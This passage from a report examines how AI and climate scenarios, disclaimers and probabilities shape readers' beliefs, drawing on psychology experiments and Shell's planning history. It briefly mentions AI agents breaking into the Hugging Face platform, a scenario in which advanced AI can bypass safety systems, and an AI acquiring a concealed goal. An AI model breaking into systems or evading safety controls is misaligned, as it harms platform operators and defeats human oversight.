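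Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the scenario itself. They found that it matched the world's total emissions so far to within 1%, and that it was the best match through mid-century under current and stated policies. The first result is weaker than it sounds, because scenarios that start from the same point stay close together for years. The second depends on which scenarios are compared. When critics applied the same approach to the next generation of scenarios, two lower-emission scenarios fitted near-term totals much better than the successor to RCP8.5. A scenario can also be useful for studying floods in 2040 but a poor guide to 2100.

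Confusing the worst case with the default also distorts judgements about policy. Hausfather and colleagues calculate that someone who takes RCP8.5 as the world's original course would credit new policies and technologies with preventing 1.7°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 0.7°C if they started from the average of the baseline scenarios. Starting from RCP8.5 therefore more than doubles the estimated progress, though Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody can know the true baseline.

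In April 2026 climate researchers retired their worst-case scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling and judged the emissions in RCP8.5's successor implausible. President Trump responded that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He treated the scenario as a failed forecast, although its designers had never called it likely. The scientists also dropped the old best case, narrowing the range at both ends, as Harvey (2026) reported in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*.

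Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities because, they say, estimating them takes subjective judgements that few in their field share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They designed the highest and lowest scenarios to mark the limits of what is plausible, and they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. Readers can therefore tell that the highest scenario is not the default, even without numerical probabilities.

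It is less clear that percentages would have prevented the misuse of RCP8.5. Readers had ignored plain advice about the 1992 scenarios, and they might have ignored a number as well. Probabilities assigned in 2011 would also have become outdated. Global emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive, so experts then might well have given very high emissions a better chance than they would today. In 2024, researchers put the chance of reaching RCP8.5's level of heating by 2100 at 0.5%, but they got that figure by treating a collection of emissions scenarios as equally probable.

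### Odds for a story and odds for a class of futures

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). This holds even if the steps depend on one another, as long as each 80% is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. With three steps the story is slightly more likely than not (51%), but with four its chance is 41%. If every step were 95% likely, a ten-step story would have a 60% chance. But a long narrative can easily contain fifty details, and at 95% each, the chance that all of them are right is less than 8%.

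A low probability for a detailed story is therefore weak evidence about whether its main idea is right. The story in which an insurer starts AI's takeover of office work in 2028 might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening exactly as described. But a bank or a tax office could go first, and the change could begin in 2027 or in another country. If there were 200 such stories, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and no two could both come true, the chance that AI does most office work by 2030 would be 20%. An official who dismissed the idea because the insurer story had a probability of 0.1% would be making a serious mistake.

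So a publisher that wants to give odds should give them for a class of futures and use the story as an example of the class. The classes must not overlap and must together cover every possibility, or the odds won't add up to 100%. The five British scenarios don't meet this standard, because the Government Office for Science says the real future will mix them. Its three capability groups come closer. In these, AI by 2030 either outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office could ask experts for odds on these three outcomes once it had decided where borderline cases belong. It would not have to say whether a boom like the one in Augmented Growth is more likely than the layoffs of Transformation Economy.

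### Odds on AI futures

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has asked experts for odds of roughly this kind. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began with 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops cancer cures on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts on average gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, leaving about half for moderate progress.

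The experts thought rapid progress less likely than the 33% a reader might assume from seeing three scenarios, though far from negligible. But their forecasts predate all the advances of 2026. The real world in 2030 may also match the rapid scenario on software but not on cancer, and somebody has to decide which scenario came closest, so the institute asked panelists to predict how their own panel would vote at the end of 2030. A forecast that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" is not quite the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress, because the vote would be close to 0% or 100% if everyone agreed in 2030 about what had happened.

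The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, attached forecasts to parts of its scenarios. Its *AI Pathways* (2025) describes two hopeful futures for 2035. In one, people rely on AI tools that they keep under close control, and in the other, decentralised and defensive technologies stop power from concentrating. The institute linked the scenarios to questions on Metaculus, where people can estimate how likely particular developments are. Readers can later check those parts of a scenario against events, even though nobody can sensibly score the whole. Linking to forecasts also suits a publisher that wants to promote a future without claiming to expect it, because the forecasters provide the odds.

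Readers can't get the probability of a scenario by multiplying the forecasts for its separate developments. If one development makes another more likely, the chance of both is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Forecasting questions also have to be precise enough to settle, which favours things that are easy to count over things that matter more, such as whether people still control the technology.

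### Policies that work in every scenario

Robust decision making, a method associated with the American research institute RAND, starts with the policies rather than with estimates of how likely each future is. Conventional analysis makes those estimates first and then picks the policy with the best average result, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to generate many plausible futures, each combining one guess about how the world works with one choice of policy. They look for a policy that does well compared with the alternatives across most of these futures, then examine what the futures in which it does badly have in common. Finally, they look for cheap ways to protect the policy against these failures.

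Conventional analysis and the robust method can use the same thousands of simulated futures. A conventional analyst would report a probability distribution, for example over temperatures in 2100. An analyst using the robust method would sort the futures into those where a policy works and those where it fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can make probabilities unnecessary. A government is choosing between a small retraining scheme, a large one, and a small one that expands automatically if unemployment among office workers passes a set level. The table gives each option's net benefit in billions of pounds. The last column gives each option's worst shortfall, the most it falls behind the best option in any of the three futures.

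| Policy | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scheme | 4 | 1 | −10 | 16 |
| Large scheme | −4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Small scheme that can expand | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The expandable scheme is never the best option, but it is never more than £4 billion worse than the best one. Officials who disagree completely about the future of AI could all accept it. Lawrence and colleagues recommend the same kind of policy for rising seas: acting now where necessary, watching for warning signs, and agreeing in advance which signs will trigger a change of plan.

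Officials need probabilities to judge whether this caution is worth its cost. The large scheme does £7 billion worse than the expandable one if progress is slow, £1 billion better if it is moderate and £4 billion better if it is rapid. If officials agree on a 50% chance of moderate progress, the large scheme is better on average only if the chance of slow progress is below about 23%. They don't have to agree on the exact chance of slow progress, only on whether it is above or below that threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put it at 28%, which would slightly favour the expandable scheme.

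Lempert and colleagues describe a real calculation of this type. An earlier study found a robust near-term strategy for cutting emissions, then calculated how likely severe climate damage and high climate variability would have to be for another strategy to be preferable. The other uncertainties in the analysis had little effect on the choice, which reduced the argument from dozens of disputed probabilities to two.

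The method also depends on less obvious judgements about likelihood. Somebody has to decide which futures to include, and Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts must choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare. If the table left out rapid progress, the small scheme's worst shortfall would be £4 billion instead of £16 billion, the same as if the government were certain that rapid progress was impossible. Including an extreme future, however, can lead a government to spend heavily on protection against something that has almost no chance of happening. Lempert and colleagues accept that predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can define the problem rigorously, or where there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

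A stress test against five published scenarios is a much cruder version of this method because it tries a policy in five futures instead of thousands. A policy that passes all five could still fail in a future nobody wrote down. But the test can show a department in which scenario its plan fails. The department then needs to know how likely that kind of future is, given its own policy, and it can ask experts without making the publisher rank the whole set.

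## What does reading a scenario do to a person's beliefs?

Officials have usually read a scenario before they estimate how likely it is, and many have spent a workshop imagining life in it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how this affects the estimate. In most of their experiments, people think an event is more likely after imagining or explaining it, even when a researcher picked the event for them. Far fewer studies have tested whether a disclaimer prevents this, and most of those concern fiction and false news reports.

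A reader may have good reason to change their mind after reading a scenario. For example, someone who first learns from *AI 2027* that AI companies might automate their own research may be right to expect faster progress. The most revealing experiments are therefore those in which people learn nothing new, because any change in their beliefs must come from the act of imagining.

### Imagining an event

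*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment conducted before the 1976 American presidential election. Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. The instructions contained no news about the campaign, so neither group had a reason to change its estimate. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, had a similar result. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

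Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect when people imagined being arrested for a crime or winning a contest. They also ran a field experiment in which some Arizona homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits subscribed when later given the chance, compared with about 20% of the others. This shows that imagining can affect what people do, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs, because the exercise may have made cable television seem more attractive without making the homeowners think they were more likely to get it.

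Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who tried to imagine having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to. An AI scenario contains events of both kinds. Most people can picture an office after layoffs, but few can picture an AI system acquiring a concealed goal, so the same scenario could make a reader more worried about jobs and less worried about losing control of AI.

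Studies have found the basic effect again with many kinds of events. Szpunar and Schacter (2013) found that people who imagined an emotional encounter several times thought it more plausible than people who imagined it once. This is relevant to officials who use the same five scenarios in one workshop after another. However, these studies test the idea with new materials and are not exact replications, and the early ones had small samples by current standards.

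Koehler's 1991 review in *Psychological Bulletin* offered a broader explanation than ease of imagining. To explain or imagine an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. Meanwhile, they interpret evidence as if the outcome were true and look for more that fits, and afterwards they find it hard to give other outcomes the same attention. On this account, a scenario's readers become too confident mainly because they neglect the alternatives. Making the scenario duller would reduce this overconfidence if ease of imagining were the whole cause, but if readers neglect alternatives, giving them a second scenario should help more.

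### Adding detail

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because an invasion followed by a suspension is only one way a suspension could happen. But the average estimate for the more detailed event was 0.47%, more than three times the 0.14% average for the suspension alone.

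In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported that one group of students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, while another group put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. They published several similar results alongside this one.

A scenario writer could defend the people who gave the higher figures by arguing that the analysts who considered only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, and that the longer question reminded the others of a real danger. In that case the detail improved their estimate, and the group with too little information made the mistake. This is a fair account of why the two groups differed and one of the better arguments for publishing scenarios, but it doesn't justify treating the details as evidence for the scenario. A reader who learns of a new route to mass unemployment should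 raise their estimate of mass unemployment slightly and give that route a lower probability than the outcome.

People often judge a detailed description to be more likely than a less detailed one that covers it, even when they can compare the two directly. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, most participants thought that Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Other researchers have reproduced this result many times. Fewer people make the error when asked how many out of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. A workshop organiser could therefore ask officials to imagine 100 possible versions of 2030 and say in how many of them AI does most office work.

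Each step added to a story makes it less probable but can make it more convincing. A scenario author who adds dates, company names and invented dialogue to help readers think concretely therefore also makes the scenario more persuasive, even with a disclaimer.

### Reading several scenarios

The usual remedy is to add a contrasting scenario, which has good experimental support. Hirt and Markman (1995) had some participants explain one possible outcome of an event and others explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the second was not its opposite, but not when participants found the second far-fetched. A publisher who pairs a carefully researched AI takeover scenario with a thin story in which everything turns out well will therefore probably not do much to balance the reader's view.

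A contrasting scenario also corrects only the beliefs on which the scenarios differ. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same fast start. The more hopeful ending may persuade readers that disaster is avoidable, but both reinforce the idea that AI companies will soon automate their own research. AI becomes more capable in all five British scenarios, so a person who imagines each one imagines that development five times.

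Considering several scenarios can lead people to assign them too much probability in total. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which he gave experts on Canada and Japan sets of mutually exclusive futures, such as ways Quebec might leave Canada or stay. He asked them to think through each future and estimate its probability. The estimates should have added up to 100%, but they came to considerably more. Once the experts had worked out how a future could happen, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas foxes and those who rely on one big idea hedgehogs. Foxes generally forecast better, but these exercises distorted their estimates more, apparently because they were more willing to take every scenario seriously.

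Publishers of AI scenarios can't always check for this error by adding up their readers' estimates. The British scenarios can overlap, so a reader could give each of the five a 30% chance of partly coming true without contradicting themselves. A publisher could avoid the problem by having readers divide 100 points among the three levels of AI capability instead.

Readers also underestimate possibilities that a set of scenarios leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". People who saw a version without several major causes should have attributed about 47% to that category, which now included the missing causes, but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing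 causes. A reader of five AI scenarios is in a similar position, except that nobody knows the full set of possibilities.

Studies of confidence have had mixed results, partly because the word can mean two things. An analyst who expects AI to displace 10% of office staff can express doubt by giving a wide range, such as 2% to 40%, or by saying that they don't trust their own forecast. Paul Schoemaker (1993) proposed using people's tendency to overrate detailed stories to counter another bias, by getting managers to take seriously futures they would otherwise dismiss. In his experiments, business students gave wider ranges after working with several scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that conflicting scenarios widened people's ranges, but that reading scenarios also made people more confident in their forecasts. Readers can apparently accept that more outcomes are possible and still feel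 they understand the subject better.

Professionals reacted somewhat differently from students. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied practitioners who were judging long-term investments in freight transport. Using scenarios had no consistent effect on their confidence, but they became keener on an investment if it did well in the scenario they had used and less keen if it did badly. Those who worked with several scenarios also came to prefer more flexible investments, which is what advocates of scenario sets hope for. The shift in keenness is more troubling for publishers of single scenarios, because the practitioners seem to have treated one hypothetical future as evidence about whether to invest.

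### Fiction labels, warnings and hypothetical questions

A fiction label is one of the clearest notices that events did not happen, but it may not stop a story from changing readers' beliefs. Green and Brock (2000) gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Some readers believed it was journalism and others believed it was fiction. The label made no detectable difference to how absorbed they became or to their beliefs afterwards. More absorbed readers held beliefs that fitted the story better, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Green and Brock could not assign people to be absorbed, so part of that link may arise because readers who already agreed with the story became more absorbed in it. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined dozens of studies and found that stories do change beliefs and attitudes,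 though the effects were small, with correlations just under 0.2.

The label may fail because it corrects a mistake readers did not make. They know that the girl is invented, but they assume that the author got the background right, including how psychiatric patients behave and how hospitals supervise them. Readers of an AI scenario can make the same distinction. When it is labeled "not a prediction", they understand that a particular insurer will not necessarily dismiss its claims staff in 2028, but they may still conclude that AI can handle insurance claims, that companies will replace people as soon as they can, and that governments react slowly.

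Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students stories containing factual errors and warned some of the students in advance that fiction can contain false information. The warned students repeated the errors in a later quiz about as often as the others. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A scenario publisher could similarly ask readers to mark each step they find doubtful, instead of relying on a warning under the title.

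A warning can help when it explains the effect it is meant to prevent. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) studied people who keep relying on a news report after learning that part of it is false. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts did little. A specific warning about how retracted information continues to influence people worked better, and it worked better still when participants were also given another account of what had happened. Even then, the retracted information kept some influence. The equivalent for a scenario set would be a notice that imagining these futures will make them seem more likely, printed with a plausible alternative.

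A disclaimer may become even less effective over time. Appel and Richter (2007) found that a fictional story influenced beliefs more strongly after two weeks than immediately after reading, perhaps because readers forgot where the information came from. If readers remember a scenario's events longer than its disclaimer, a survey taken on the day of publication will overstate the disclaimer's lasting effect.

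A hypothetical question can influence people even though it asserts nothing. Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001) asked participants how they would react if strong evidence emerged that cakes and pastries were much healthier than people think. Those who answered were later more likely to choose cake over fruit, apparently without noticing the influence. Like a scenario, the question asked them to suppose something. But an official deciding on a retraining budget has more time and more reason to check their reasoning than someone choosing a snack.

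Newer research on warnings has turned to persuasion by chatbots. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people stated a belief and then talked for at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change it. Some read a general warning first, and in one study another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. As the title indicates, the intervention gave some protection. Scenario disclaimers may not do the same. A warning about persuasion puts readers on guard by telling them that someone is trying to change their minds, whereas a disclaimer tells them that nobody is, so some may relax.

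### Experiments with messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on news headlines, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. On a five-point scale, the headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which replicated the result. However, the effect was weaker on a ten-point scale and did not survive correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines made people care less about present harms, which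 participants continued to think more likely.

Telling people that AI will arrive soon seems to have little effect. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults short texts in which experts predicted that AI would replace workers in a wide range of professions. The texts gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university account of the study, only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggested that people may have found the distant date more believable. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and similar policies hardly changed. An author who sets an AI scenario in the near future to make it urgent could therefore lose readers who don't believe the date.

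Both studies presented their material as news or expert predictions, so they measured the effect of claims, not of stories that readers were only supposed to imagine. Both also took place in 2024, and readers may react differently now that some of the events have happened. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, suggests they might. Participants in its focus groups at first dismissed warnings about future AI as conjecture. For the next round, Engagious replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with a simple account of how AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the account had made the future problems seem real. Focus groups without random assignment can't establish how large the effect was, but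 a real precedent would make a scenario easier to imagine.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, one on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and one on cyberattacks against satellites with 894. Some participants spent a few minutes writing about how the event would affect their own lives, with an AI system that suggested the next words. Others read a text by experts, and a third group used the same AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The satellite experiment is the closest test of the effect of reading a scenario, because its expert text was a NATO workshop's scenario about the everyday consequences of a hypothetical attack.

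Personal writing made the attack feel closer by 0.90 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing and by 0.38 compared with reading the NATO scenario, which implies that reading the scenario made it feel closer by roughly 0.5. Personal writing raised support for protective policies by 0.67 and 0.54 on the same comparisons, so reading raised it by only about 0.13. People who read the scenario therefore felt considerably closer to the danger but barely changed their views on policy, while people who wrote themselves into it changed both. In the science funding experiment, personal writing had less influence on policy views, with an effect of 0.16 standard deviations compared with reading the expert text and no significant effect compared with unrelated writing. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject, which suggests that AI scenarios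 may affect a general audience more than specialists.

Feeling closer to a future does not reliably lead people to support action on it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which American parents read AI-written letters about climate change from the year 2050. The letters increased their empathy with people living then, but neither a general nor a personalised version changed their support for climate policy or their donations. In some cases, a scenario may change little because many readers are already worried and want action. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. Hopeful messages may change views more. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*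 (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports that, in a study of 2,142 people, those given a positive account of AI's effect on the environment became more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. A benign scenario, which publishers often add for balance, may therefore influence policy views at least as much as a frightening one.

To find out what would build public demand for regulation, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Extinction risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. They argue that *AI 2027* loses force with the public because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic. That is a reasonable guess, and it fits the experiment with hard-to-picture symptoms, but they did not test the scenario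 itself. One of them works at the Centre for Future Generations, which publishes its own scenarios.

People who seek out a long discussion of AI risk may react more strongly than people who see a headline in a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study had no comparison group. An audience whose average estimate starts at about 50% is not typical, but it may resemble the people who read a long AI scenario to the end.

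### How 32 members of the public read the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science tried out its 2023 scenarios on the public before publishing them. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, and each attended one workshop in person and one online. The workshops are the best record of ordinary people reading a government's AI scenarios with a spoken disclaimer, though they were not an experiment. At the start, participants learned that the scenarios focused on risks that could arise without new regulation. Facilitators reminded them throughout that this focus was the reason no scenario was particularly positive, not that better futures were implausible.

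The Government Office for Science recorded how plausible they found each one.

| Scenario | Participants' view of its plausibility |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible; some thought it was "already starting to happen" |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the public backlash; a few expected only teething problems |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly |
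| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Mixed; some found it quite plausible because AI was developing so fast |
| AI Disappoints | Divided; some remembered earlier technologies that had not lived up to the hype |

Participants regarded mass job losses as inevitable despite the facilitators' reminders. The scenarios may not have caused this belief, since participants had expressed more concern than excitement about AI before reading them. Nobody recorded how plausible participants found such futures beforehand, and no second group read the scenarios without the reminders. The office cautions that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked.

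The two scenarios that participants found most believable contradict each other on access and safety, and the office scored them at opposite ends of its scales for both. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, powerful models are unsafe and open to everyone, whereas in AI Disrupts the Workforce they are technically safe and a few companies control them. Participants were judging plausibility, not probability, so they made no logical error in finding both believable. But their answers resemble those of Tetlock's experts, who found each future convincing while they were thinking about it.

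Participants also found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The office thought its own focus on risk was probably part of the reason. Films and novels may also contribute, since they depict many AI disasters in detail but few successes. The experiments on imagining suggest that these participants would come to think the risks more likely than the benefits, even after reading a balanced set of scenarios. They preferred AI Disappoints because it did not frighten them, and one noted with relief that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

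Small differences in wording may also have affected how participants reacted. In the report's main summary, the most advanced system in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge may have become too general to evaluate fully. In the summary printed with the workshop results, it may be able to bypass safety systems, which is considerably more alarming. One participant worried about AI that would "get smarter than you and can bypass security". If the workshops used the second version, participants were reacting partly to a danger that the main summary does not mention.

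### An experiment that would test a disclaimer

No published experiment appears to have given people an AI scenario with and without a disclaimer and compared their beliefs. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by taking one scenario, such as the story in which an insurer starts the automation of office work, and randomly assigning people to seven groups.

| Group | What people read | Notice |
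|---|---|---|
| A | An unrelated article | None |
| B | The scenario's factual claims about AI, as a plain list | None |
| C | The scenario | None |
| D | The scenario | "This is not a prediction" |
| E | The scenario | The same, with an explanation that imagining a future makes it seem more likely |
| F | The scenario and a plausible contrasting one | None |
| G | The scenario and a plausible contrasting one | "These are not predictions" |

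Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI will do most office work by 2030, however that comes about. To use invented numbers, if the average estimate was 20% in group A, 24% in B and 30% in C, the facts would account for four points of the ten-point increase from A to C, and the story form for the other six. The four points could reflect ordinary learning. If group D's average was 29%, the standard disclaimer would have removed only one of the six points due to the story form. If group F's was 25%, the contrasting scenario would have removed five.

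Participants should also estimate the chance of the exact story and say whether they think the publisher expects it to happen. The last question matters because a disclaimer might make clear to readers in group D that the government is not predicting mass automation, yet not stop them from coming to expect it themselves. That result would satisfy a ministry worried about headlines, but not one that wants its officials to keep an open mind about the future.

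The disclaimer could backfire, because readers may trust a publisher more if it admits what it does not know. Researchers should therefore test whether the disclaimer strengthens or weakens belief in the scenario. They should also repeat the questions two weeks later, when readers may have forgotten the notice, and include a task that requires readers to give something up, such as making a donation or choosing between two budgets.

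The questions need to be worded as carefully as the notices. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey of 1,026 people about six possible AI developments, warns that different descriptions of similar milestones have led even experts to give very different dates. In a survey of AI researchers published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, the group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to the full automation of every occupation until 2116. Differences that large could easily hide an effect of a few percentage points, so every group has to answer identical questions.

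The study would also need roughly 11,000 people, about 1,570 in each of the seven groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost exactly that many across their three experiments. A government that publishes scenarios for all its departments could start with a smaller trial among its own officials, using only groups C, D and F, before publishing the next set.

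## How do decision makers use scenario sets?

Even a scenario that changes what people believe may not change what they do. Pierre Wack learned this at Royal Dutch/Shell, where he ran the planning department's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. In his Harvard Business Review article *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he wrote that his team's early scenarios met most definitions of a good set but had no effect on the company's decisions.

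### Why Shell's first scenarios failed

Shell first tried the method at its French company. Planners there built four scenarios from two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market. A simple strategy followed from each scenario, but the strategies conflicted. The first set for the whole group covered a wider range. In one scenario trends continued, in another oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, in a third growth was slow, and in a fourth coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Each scenario was internally consistent, but top managers could not see what to do with the set.

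These managers were used to uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, using geological theory and experience of similar rock formations to judge the odds. The scenarios gave them no similar way to judge the odds, so Wack's team studied what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. The planners found no country with both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the revenue. They concluded that producers would restrict supply and prices would rise sharply, though they did not know when or by how much.

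In September 1972, Wack's team presented two families of scenarios. In one, an oil shock came around 1975 and governments or markets dealt with it in different ways. In the other, the world had enough energy. The team included the second family to show managers how much would have to go right for their existing plans to work. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles": huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war, accident or surge in demand while the industry had no spare capacity.

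The presentation persuaded top management to use scenarios more widely and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the presentation. Wack's aim then shifted from producing a good document to "changing the image of reality in the heads of critical decision makers".

In the 1973 scenarios, the planners put this into practice by telling exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refiners and marketers that their industry would soon grow slowly. They also added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. The oil embargo began that October, and Wack wrote that it convinced any managers who still had doubts. It is therefore difficult to separate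 the influence of his scenarios from that of the embargo.

Wack was also describing his own work. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives in Oxford, is sceptical of the management literature's legend about that work. In this account, Shell used scenarios to convince its own managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. The company gave its first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries.

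Wack's team thought the oil shock was the most likely outcome and designed the alternative scenarios to look implausible. A publisher can share Wack's aim of getting readers to stop assuming that the next decade will resemble the last, but decline to say which future is most likely. The Government Office for Science does not favour any of its five AI scenarios, but it wants them to challenge policymakers, so it still intends to influence its readers.

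Wack always wanted a set to include one unsurprising scenario. He thought it rarely came true, but he had learned that managers would reject the whole exercise if no scenario resembled their own outlook. This is a problem for publishers, because the familiar scenario that persuades sceptics to take part is also the one they are most likely to adopt as their forecast.

### Testing, reframing and justifying

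Decision makers can use a scenario set to test a decision, to change how they see a problem, or to justify something they have already decided. Suppose a ministry is considering a subsidy for data centres. If it has a draft plan and checks how the plan would fare in each scenario, it is testing the plan. If it has no plan, and the scenarios lead officials to ask whether Britain's real weakness is expensive electricity, they have changed how they see the problem. If ministers have already promised the subsidy and officials search the scenarios for reasons to support it, they are justifying the decision.

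Shell used its 1972 set in more than one of these ways. It asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two versions of the oil shock, with a more comfortable scenario as a check. This tested decisions, although Wack cared more about changing how managers understood the oil market.

Using scenarios to justify a policy can leave the same written record as using them to test it. In either case, a ministry could hold a workshop, fill in a table and truthfully report that its subsidy did well in four scenarios out of five. An outsider might suspect justification if ministers had announced the policy before the workshop, if nobody had written down what would count as failure, or if the workshop didn't change the plan. None of these signs is conclusive, since a good plan may also pass a fair test unchanged.

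Officials often have to explain a decision after making it, and they can honestly use a scenario to illustrate their reasons. It is misleading, however, to present that explanation as evidence that they tested the decision. A set without probabilities makes this easier, because a user can emphasise whichever future suits the policy without contradicting the publisher. A department can still cite the scenarios in support of a policy the government has adopted, even when they carry the notice "not a statement of policy".

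### Studies of scenario use in government

Shell's warnings to governments had less effect than its presentations to managers. After discussing the coming crisis with officials, Wack's team concluded that governments would react only after it happened.

Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro of the European Environment Agency took a more hopeful view in 2009, describing scenario planning as a space where policymakers can picture, rehearse and test strategies. That year they also oversaw the agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of the evidence by Robert Lempert of RAND and three colleagues at RAND Europe. The reviewers examined 52 publications and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim for scenarios.

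Only one empirical study was identified on whether organisations that use scenarios perform better. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, companies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. Scenarios may have helped, but profitable companies can also more easily afford planners.

The evidence on learning was somewhat better. Managers and others concerned with a Californian water agency attended workshops that used scenario methods to explore climate change. Afterwards, they understood the problem better, and their views on how to respond had shifted. In Wack's terms, the workshops had begun to change the picture in people's heads. That alone does not show that the agency made better decisions.

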